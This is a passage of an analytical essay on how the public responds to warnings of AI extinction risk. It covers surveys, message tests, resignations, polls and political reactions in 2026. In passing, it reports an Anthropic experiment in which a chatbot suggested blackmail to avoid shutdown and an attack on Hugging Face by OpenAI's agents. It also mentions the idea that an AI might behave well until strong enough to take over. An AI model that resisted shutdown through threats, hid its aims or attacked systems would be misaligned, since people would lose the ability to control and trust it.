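People hear far more alarming claims than they can investigate, so they need quick ways to reject most of them. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. Thelot also compares fears about AI with religious prophecies in which a corrupt world suffers terribly, is rescued, and becomes a paradise. In the AI version, machines take people's jobs and threaten to destroy humanity until researchers learn to control them and bring about an age of abundance. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as a sign of ancient anxieties.

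Mockery can be a sound response to a prediction of doom, as it was to Harold Camping's. Camping, a Californian radio preacher, announced that Judgement Day would come on 21 May 2011. He had calculated the date from the Bible, and an earlier calculation had pointed to 1994. People threw parties to mock him, while some of his followers spent their savings on advertising the end. The people who laughed could dismiss his prediction without studying his arithmetic, because his method had already failed once and he had no evidence that anyone could examine apart from his reading of scripture.

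Ridicule failed against *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about the damage done by pesticides. The book opens with a fable about a town where the birds have disappeared and people are falling ill. The pesticide maker Monsanto responded with a parody called "The Desolate Year", in which insects overrun an America without pesticides. The parody cleverly answered Carson's apocalyptic style, but her evidence was about dead birds and chemical residues, which other scientists could measure. President Kennedy's science advisers supported much of her case in 1963, and the United States banned most uses of the pesticide DDT in 1972.

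Both warnings sounded apocalyptic, so an apocalyptic tone alone can't separate good warnings from bad ones. Thelot's comparison with religion has the same weakness, since one of its examples of the rescue stage is scientists finding a way to divert an asteroid, and a real asteroid could someday threaten the Earth. The list of failed dates is a good reason to distrust people who calculate the end from scripture. It is weaker evidence about extinction in general, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction to it.

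Mockery would be a better filter for false alarms if people first checked whether informed people with nothing to gain share the worry, and whether the warning rests on evidence others can examine. Rachel Carson's warning about pesticides passes both checks, while Harold Camping's prediction of the end of the world fails both. AI risk does fairly well on the first, since many academic researchers take it seriously, though they disagree widely about how likely it is. It does worse on the second, because nobody can yet examine a system capable of taking over. Some doomers also expect such a system to behave well until it is strong enough to do so, which lets them explain away years of good behaviour.

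Shlegeris, like Camping, at least gave a deadline. If life is still normal in November 2027, people will probably quote his post as another failed prophecy. But he gave that outcome about an 80% chance, so it should count only slightly against him.

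## What changes people's minds about AI risk?

Some people who hear the case for worrying about AI start to worry, at least briefly. Campaigners tend to assume that people in general will, but most tests of such warnings have measured quick reactions in groups that don't closely resemble the public, and several of the people running the tests were testing their own side's arguments.

### Jobs, children and extinction

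*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would lead people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It compared eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling, so they could not rate every message highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

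Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, all three of which did about equally well. Existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their results when they write in their summary that it was the worst theme in every demographic group. It was worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues probably hoped for a different result, since they say that early warnings of mortal danger drew them to the cause. They suggest three reasons. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

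One exception they discuss is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which affected public opinion even though its subject was mass death. They argue that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many older people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, extinction may be a weak theme only until people have a real event to connect it with.

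A more basic limit is that the test only ranks messages against one another, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. The jobs messages may also have won because people already worry about their jobs, in which case the messages changed nobody's mind. And people who choose a message in a survey may not act on it. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

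A message can also persuade people without being true. In early 2026 Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, tested a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that no credible research supports the figure. ITIF has an interest in calming people down, but its objection is sound. Blue Rose measured how well the claim moved voters, not whether it was accurate.

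### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and objected, for example, that models trained on human writing may understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

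*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an audience's anonymous estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Eighty-nine people answered both before and after the event, and the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That change is less dramatic than it sounds, because the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted 40–60% as 50% and 60–80% as 70%, so any rise in the median had to be at least 20 points. Most people, 54, gave the same answer twice, while 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

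The people who changed their views were mainly those who knew least about AI risk. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

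The groups arrived with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs as the newcomers did. Newcomers may have raised theirs because the argument was new to them, because they held their opinions loosely, or because they felt more pressure to agree with the speaker. The drop among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

People who choose to attend such a lecture aren't typical. Their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. The Harvard question also required people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which rules out one of the main ways the danger might shrink. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, and no comparison group heard a different talk. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17%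 to 28%, but an hour with a persuasive speaker can raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

An opposing speaker might have cancelled out much of the effect. Before a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, about two-thirds of the audience agreed that AI research posed an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for that view, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. By the end, the share who agreed had fallen by a few points.

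### What people take from a frightening article

Critics of AI hype often complain about writers who describe models as though they think and decide. If such language misleads the public, changing it should change what readers believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They recruited Americans through Prolific to read seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. In the same passage, some participants read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

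The wording made little difference to the 718 people who read these packets. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured both versions having about the same effect, and the last was inconclusive. So the popular theory that such wording leads the public to overrate AI looks weak, at least for a single reading. Reading the same language every day for years might have a different effect.

Hou and colleagues also checked whether one session could change anyone's views by giving another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophe. One of the articles warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward, the 97 people in this group had a more negative opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe.

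They measured the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For AI's effect on society it was about 147,000, meaning the answers were that many times more likely if reading the packet had changed people's views than if it hadn't. For safety testing it was about 37. A large Bayes factor shows that a change is very probably real, but not how large it is.

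The packet's effect on fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive, although that fear is central to most arguments that AI could cause extinction. The articles evidently gave people a more negative view of AI, but it isn't clear that people accepted the argument about control. The result on safety testing is also hard to interpret, because people answered different questions before and after reading. If the later questions invited more pessimism, the answers would have become gloomier even without the articles. The result on society doesn't have this problem, because that question was the same both times.

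In randomised experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, extinction headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of existential harm, which suggests that reading a warning shifts opinion a little. Some campaigners claim much larger effects. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. But the participants were reporting their own change of mind, right after reading material plainly meant to produce one.

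*AI X-Risk in the News*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a somewhat better method, in which people rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing a news item. The median rating rose by more than 2.5 points for an item from The Economist. This may be because trusted publications are more persuasive, or because that item had better arguments.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

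An experiment could separate the speaker's effect from the argument's by giving everyone the same warning and changing only the name attached to it. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that does this for extinction warnings, comparing a scientist, an executive, a politician and a former employee. In an online experiment about AI's effects on the environment, it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. A 2023 YouGov test also suggests a small effect, since naming the technology leaders who wanted a pause raised support by only four points.

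In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, American voters judged statements about AI by Sam Altman and other prominent people without knowing who had made them. Repeating the test with the names attached would show how much each name improves or worsens voters' opinion of the statement.

Surveys about trust give a hint of whose warnings might change minds. According to CARMA, a media-analysis company, chief executives account for almost half of the commentators quoted on AI but are among the least trusted, while academics are the most trusted. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a fifth of Americans trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and university researchers were among the sources the rest trusted. But people may say they trust professors and still be more impressed by a warning from someone who has worked on AI systems.

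People may also listen more closely to someone who speaks against his own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, students read an argument about the powers of prosecutors that came from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded few of them when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but he was very persuasive when he argued that they should have more. By this logic, Jacob Coxon's lack of shares in Anthropic should have made him more persuasive. Someone who already believes that Dario Amodei is risking his own business by warning about AI would take the warning more seriously than someone who believes he is advertising his business.

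In political science, an "elite cue" is a signal from a prominent person that people rely on to form their own opinion. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the closest thing to a test of such cues on catastrophic risk. Engagious, a research firm, played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. One script, played in late July 2026, argued that people should worry because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

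For the second round in mid-August, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect and that warnings of catastrophe no longer sounded like fearmongering. Participants brought up *2001*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because the new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction.

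That admission is one reason to be careful with the result. Engagious changed several parts of the script at once, used small discussion groups instead of random assignment, and gives no sample size. Still, the result fits what Trippenbach and colleagues wrote about *The Day After*, that a warning of catastrophe needs an event people can picture. In the first round, people supported six proposed measures, including a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, which suggests that fear may matter less to policy than campaigners suppose.

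### Three resignations

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the attention Coxon received with the response to the earlier resignations of Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma. Leike had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, and Sharma had worked on safeguards at Anthropic.

| Who resigned | What the post said | Views | Opinion on data centres at the time |
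|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million | Barely a public issue |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours | Moving from an even split to majority opposition |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The companies were "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days | At least 71% opposed one in their area |

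Coxon's post got about 16 times as many views as Leike's and 100 times as many as Sharma's had in its first two days. But X can count someone twice if they see a post twice, so the number of views isn't the number of people who saw it. Lichtenberg overlooks this when he later writes of more than 100 million accounts. Views also don't measure agreement, since some people presumably viewed the post to laugh at it.

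Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities, while Coxon said that the AI race as a whole might kill people. This difference may partly explain why the posts differed in reach. Lichtenberg and others have also suggested other explanations.

**Real incidents.** By September the public had some reason to find the warning plausible, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives some evidence that awareness was already rising. Since 2022 this campaign group has asked Americans on Prolific, without mentioning AI, to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI or something like it rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% at the end of August 2026, about a week before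 Coxon resigned.

If each survey had 300 participants, chance would rarely produce a rise of ten points. But Prolific's users may follow technology more closely than most people, and the group says the 34% isn't very meaningful. In the August 2025 YouGov poll, which gave people a list of causes, only 16% of Americans picked AI. The incident can't have caused the whole rise, since most of the people Engagious interviewed in mid-August had never heard of it.

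Readers might have dismissed one unhappy former employee, but safety researchers still at Anthropic soon backed him. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks supported his account, and Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate". Their support probably turned a resignation into a news story. Hubinger may have helped by giving a figure and saying plainly what it referred to. The number of insiders can't be what mattered, because the employees' statement in July had more than 1,100 signatures from inside the companies.

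Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is that the public was already angry with the AI industry for another reason, its data centres. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 64% of Americans didn't think building data centres rapidly was good, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both welcomed the industry and then moved to restrict it.

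People who resent an industry may be more willing to believe the worst about it. Public resentment of AI went beyond electricity. In an early 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research, published by the environmental campaign group Climate Power (2026), people who thought AI would hurt their electric bill outnumbered those who thought it would help by 20 percentage points. The gap was 49 points for the number of jobs in the country and 50 for the privacy of their data. Data centres may have given people a local, visible target for a more general dislike of AI.

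**Chance.** Sometimes a post spreads because a few widely followed accounts happened to share it early. A 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed how much such accidents can matter. About 14,000 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some couldn't see other people's choices. The rest were split into eight groups and could see how often their own group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song's success otherwise depended a lot on luck. One song came first in one group and 40th in another.

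The July statement helps narrow down these explanations. It appeared after the Hugging Face attack and months after most people had turned against data centres, yet Lichtenberg counts it among the episodes that produced no comparable political response. After Coxon's post, by contrast, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. The attack and the backlash can therefore help explain why 2026 was different from 2024, but not why September was different from July. The remaining explanations are Coxon's personal story, his blunter language, the approaching election and luck. With only one such case, it isn't possible to measure how much each contributed.

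### How belief can feed on itself

In a 1999 article, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another way alarm can grow, which they called an availability cascade. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. When a few people talk about a danger, others find it easier to imagine and more plausible, and then talk about it themselves, which persuades still more people. Some people also join in because they don't want to look callous or foolish. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump, where they thought public alarm went well beyond what the evidence supported.

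Google searches show how a single vivid case can attract attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the May 2023 statement on extinction and that year's Bletchley Park summit barely affected searches for "AI regulation". Those searches rose in August 2025, and searches for "AI suicide" rose much more, after news that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot.

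Economists developed the related idea of an information cascade in the early 1990s to explain why sensible people might copy one another and all end up wrong. The explanation doesn't depend on emotion or poor memory. In a simple version, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person has one piece of private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. People announce one by one whether they believe the claim. Each knows the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them, and anyone who finds the two sides evenly balanced goes by their own evidence.

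Ann goes first. Her evidence says the claim is true, so she says she believes it. Ben's evidence agrees with hers, and so does he. If it had disagreed, the two pieces would have cancelled out and he would have said the claim was false, so everyone can tell that Ann and Ben both had favourable evidence. Cara's evidence says the claim is false. The chance that it is true, given all three pieces, is

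(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.147 / 0.210 = 70%.

So Cara should ignore her own evidence and say she believes the claim. Dan comes next and knows that Cara would have said this whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her. He is therefore in the same position she was in, and he copies Ann and Ben too. If a million people follow, their agreement will still reflect only the evidence of the first two.

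A cascade can therefore make a claim look far better supported than it is, but that doesn't show the claim is false. In the example, the first two people both have correct evidence 49% of the time and misleading evidence 9% of the time. The rest of the time they disagree, and the next two people start afresh. So when a cascade begins, it is right about 84% of the time, because 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84. Someone who learns that a belief spread in this way should give it the weight of two people's evidence, however many people hold it. Disbelief can spread in the same way. If Ann and Ben had laughed at the claim, Cara should have laughed too, even if she had good evidence for it.

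The model fits Coxon's post only loosely. Hubinger and Marks worked on the problem themselves and had little reason to copy him. Also, someone who shares a post may not believe it. People are also more stubborn than Cara. In a 2010 reanalysis of laboratory experiments, Georg Weizsäcker found that participants often stuck to their own evidence when they would have done better to follow the others. When pollsters repeated general questions that September, the answers hardly changed, so perhaps attention to AI risk spread much faster than belief in it. Availability may explain that attention better, because so many people were talking about the same post.

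### Who pays to persuade the public?

Kuran and Sunstein called people who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and both sides of the AI debate now employ some. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes creators who make videos with support from AI safety groups. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, supports experienced creators on condition that 60% of their work during that time is about AI's effects on society.

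These groups pay creators because they have trouble reaching people themselves. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel's videos in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another creator to collaborate on got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on the popular channel SciShow got 1.8 million. View counts don't measure whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

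Creators also learn what gets clicks. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The new title may have been defensible, but a creator who applies this lesson often enough will end up choosing the most frightening detail in every paper.

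The industry's money goes mainly to super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Meta has its own committees. Safe to Say, which drafts messages for campaigners, gives the industry's total as $175 million in a sample talking point, but a talking point isn't a reliable source for an exact sum.

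The Future of Life Institute would need about a century, at $100,000 a month, to spend what Leading the Future raised by the end of 2025, but this comparison understates the safety side's funding. Safety donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on research groups, fellowships and advice to governments. The AI company Anthropic also gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI regulation.

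The political advertisements have mostly avoided mentioning extinction. Currier (2026) quotes a New York Times report on Public First Action's first campaign, which warned voters in northern New Jersey about AI scams. An affiliate of Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, over his former job at the data company Palantir and the company's work for the immigration authorities. Both committees apparently agree with Trippenbach and colleagues that talking about existential risk doesn't win votes.

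Paying creators doesn't necessarily persuade them, either. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, has interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his own channel, without sponsorship, and has also interviewed critics of the industry's hype. He said in a statement that he takes all these views seriously, but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

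## What do ridicule and distrust do to opinion and politics?

A Quinnipiac University Poll in late September 2026 found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all, and only 3% had a lot. Those leaders had given some of the best-publicised warnings about AI that month, so people don't seem to judge the danger mainly by whether they trust the person describing it.

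At least 47% of the sample were both concerned about human survival and distrustful of the people in charge of AI, since the two groups, at 73% and 74%, add up to 147%.

Voters also combined distrust of technology executives with fear of AI well before the warnings of 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a July 2023 survey of 1,001 voters in which 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. About three in four Democrats, and the same share of Republicans, thought AI could eventually threaten human existence. The think tank that commissioned the survey favours a cautious approach to AI, so the survey's wording may have encouraged such answers, but Quinnipiac, which has no such leaning, found much the same.

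### Does distrust make people doubt the danger?

Someone who distrusts an AI company may disbelieve its warnings, or may believe them but doubt that the company can be trusted to handle the danger, which is a reason to want outside rules. Either kind of person could give the company the same low score for trust.

The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that, in Politico's poll of 13 to 15 September, about half of respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Another 26% called the warnings a marketing strategy to make the products seem more powerful or important. Yet two weeks later, about three-quarters of Americans distrusted the executives. Many people apparently think the executives are sincere but still don't want them in charge.

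The 26% is also a rough upper limit on the share of people who had stopped worrying by then because they thought the warnings were marketing. The true share is probably lower, because a person can think the warnings are marketing and still fear AI, as the New Republic's writer did.

Other evidence links distrust to demand for rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given the share who distrusted the leaders, at least 60% must have held both views. The Straits Times reports that in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, many people doubted that the companies could regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards. CBS News also linked doubts about the companies to calls for government restrictions.

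These are correlations, and people who are frightened of AI may come to distrust the companies because they are building it. Distrust could also slightly lower belief in the danger while other things, such as the attack on Hugging Face, raised it by more. It would be informative to compare concern among people who trust the companies with concern among those who don't, but none of the polls described here appears to have published that comparison.

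The warnings are unlikely to be the main reason people distrust the executives. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a May survey of 1,566 registered voters, gives each executive a net rating, the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. Dario Amodei, who warns the most, scored −33. Sam Altman scored −51 and Mark Zuckerberg −66, although Zuckerberg had called doomsday talk irresponsible. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which sells familiar office software, scored −3. Voters seem to be judging the executives by what they already know about each company, and many have probably disliked Facebook for years.

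### Who should make the rules?

People who want rules for AI don't necessarily trust the government to write them. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults in May 2026, two-thirds thought that government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately. In the Veleonis survey, 58% of voters favoured more federal regulation and 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. At least 41% must therefore have held both views.

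Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found similarly muddled opinions in December 2025. Eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach, but they disagreed about who should oversee AI: 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first, which is odd given how little people trust its leaders. Some voters may have thought only the companies understand the technology, or disliked the other options more.

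Neither party has fully taken advantage of this. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published five weeks before the midterm elections, found that 42% of registered voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better, while 29% thought the Republicans would. The other 29% saw no difference or had no opinion, a larger share than on any of the other six issues. In the same poll, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI. A politician can therefore promise safety in general with very little political risk, but will find it harder to say which agency should have the power to stop a model.

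### Trump calls the danger a hoax

In a series of posts on Monday 14 September, President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as part of a "sick conspiracy". According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped fear of AI with climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into his links with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that day he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia during Huang's on-stage interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

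Some of Trump's allies had already encouraged distrust of AI warnings. David Sacks had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected to the election. In this version of the elite claim, experts and officials are the elite, and technology investors side with ordinary people.

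Trump also asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but Scott Alexander uses much the same observation as evidence that the executives are sincere.

A president's posts can influence opinion even if they contain no new argument, because few people can judge the danger for themselves and many follow the politicians they already support. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that the opinions of people who follow politics most closely tend to shift in the same direction when leaders of both parties agree and diverge when the leaders disagree. In an experiment published in 2019, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Republicans, on average, moved towards whichever position they heard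 was his.

Climate change is the obvious precedent. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright found in Gallup's polls that just under half of both Democrats and Republicans thought in 1998 that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Party leaders moved apart during that decade, but so did the news their supporters watched, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

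Republicans got a much less consistent cue about AI. In the week Trump called the danger a hoax, Senator Ted Cruz's remark that it was "scary as hell" was still in the news, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, was calling for curbs on the industry. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on the two days after the posts, suggests that many Republicans hadn't decided what to think of Trump's policy. Of the Republicans surveyed, 77% approved of him as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% weren't sure. Asked about their own priorities, 73% of Republicans chose safety over innovation, slightly fewer than the 80% of Democrats who did.

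### Did the posts divide the parties?

Politico's poll, taken around the time of the posts, found the parties fairly close on the danger of AI. An Associated Press and NORC poll later in September found a much larger gap between them on the pace of development. Because the polls covered different questions, the larger gap doesn't show that the posts pushed Republicans away in between.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
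|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Politico | 13–15 September | Pause development to reduce risks | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AP-NORC | Late September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The first two rows come from The Blaze and cover people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The first row is a sum of rounded figures, so it could be off by about a point.

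The comparison can't show what the posts did, because the questions are different. A Republican may think AI is quite likely to be dangerous and still not think it is developing too fast, if he expects China to build it anyway. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to consider competing with other countries and economic growth very important. Politico's question about a pause is closer to AP-NORC's question about pace, and the gap on Politico's question was already 14 points. That leaves only about eight of the 22 points to explain, and some of those may be due to chance or to differences in how the two pollsters sorted people into parties.

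Trump published the posts on the second day of Politico's three-day poll, so some respondents had probably seen them. The poll therefore isn't a clean measurement of opinion before the posts, either.

The parties also differed before September. Fox News found in December 2025 that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favour rapid AI development. The share of voters who were very or extremely worried about AI had risen by seven points in two years overall, and by ten points among Democrats. In 2025 Pew Research Center reported that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, after several years in which Republicans had been more concerned. Republicans may have become more relaxed about AI because a president they like was promoting it, but that change began long before he called the danger a hoax.

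A better test would compare each party's answers to the same question before and after the posts. Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac repeated general questions in September and got almost the same totals as before, but the totals would also look steady if concern had risen among Democrats and fallen about as much among Republicans. The question would ideally be about extinction, since the general questions weren't about the danger that Trump denied. No such poll appears to have been published.

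Few people in either party trust AI companies to give safety enough priority. In a December 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, reported in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025), 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans did. A politician who wants Republicans to dismiss the danger may therefore find it easier to blame the companies for the warnings than to defend the companies.

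### Do people keep quiet to avoid looking foolish?

Ridicule could also affect politics without changing anyone's mind about AI. People who are worried about it may say nothing because they expect others to laugh. Psychologists call this self-silencing. The others may then conclude that hardly anyone is worried. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group hold a view but wrongly think that most of the others don't.

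In a 2000 experiment, Leslie Janes and James Olson showed some students a recording of a person making fun of someone else, and showed others a recording of a person making fun of himself. Students in the first group were afterwards more likely to go along with what they thought were other people's opinions, even though the joke had not been about them. If this result holds outside a laboratory, mocking one doomer in public could make bystanders more cautious about what they say.

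Most of the measurements come from research on climate change. In 2016 Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim reported that students who wrongly thought their peers were unconcerned about the climate were less willing to discuss it, mainly because they expected to seem less competent. In a 2022 study of 6,119 Americans, Gregg Sparkman, Geiger and Elke Weber found that 66% to 80% supported various major climate policies, but that people on average guessed that only 37% to 43% did. Peter Andre and colleagues found a similar mistake in a 2024 study of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. In that study, 69% said they would give 1% of their income each month to fight global warming, but people guessed on average that 43% would.

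Part of this may be because people who don't know a percentage tend to guess near the middle, which makes them underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. But that can't explain why the Americans in Sparkman's study guessed less than half when the true figure was at least two-thirds.

Such mistakes seem to have little effect on what people say. In 2018 Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies of whether people speak up more when they think others agree with them. They found a correlation of about 0.1, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in people's willingness to speak.

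Nobody seems to have properly tested for self-silencing about AI risk. The closest test is the Rethink Priorities survey that asked people to guess how many Americans expected extinction within ten years. Their guesses were slightly too high, which is the opposite of the pattern for climate change. This doesn't rule out self-silencing, because few people held the view and people usually overestimate the size of small minorities.

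A better study would ask about a view that most people hold, such as support for independent safety standards. Researchers could ask people for their own view and their guess about everyone else's, then tell half of them the true level of support and measure who becomes more willing to raise the subject at work or write to a representative. Concern about extinction is harder to test this way because the true level could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, depending on how the question is worded.

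If many people have been keeping quiet, opinion could appear to change suddenly. Timur Kuran has argued that people who hide their views can all start to express them once a few others have done so safely. Some of what happened in September 2026 looks like that, but politicians who spoke up for the first time may have learned about the danger only that week.

### Who else gives the warning now?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. So did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, former Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. Most of these signatories had nothing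 to do with technology, whereas the 2023 pause letter had mostly attracted people who worked in or around it.

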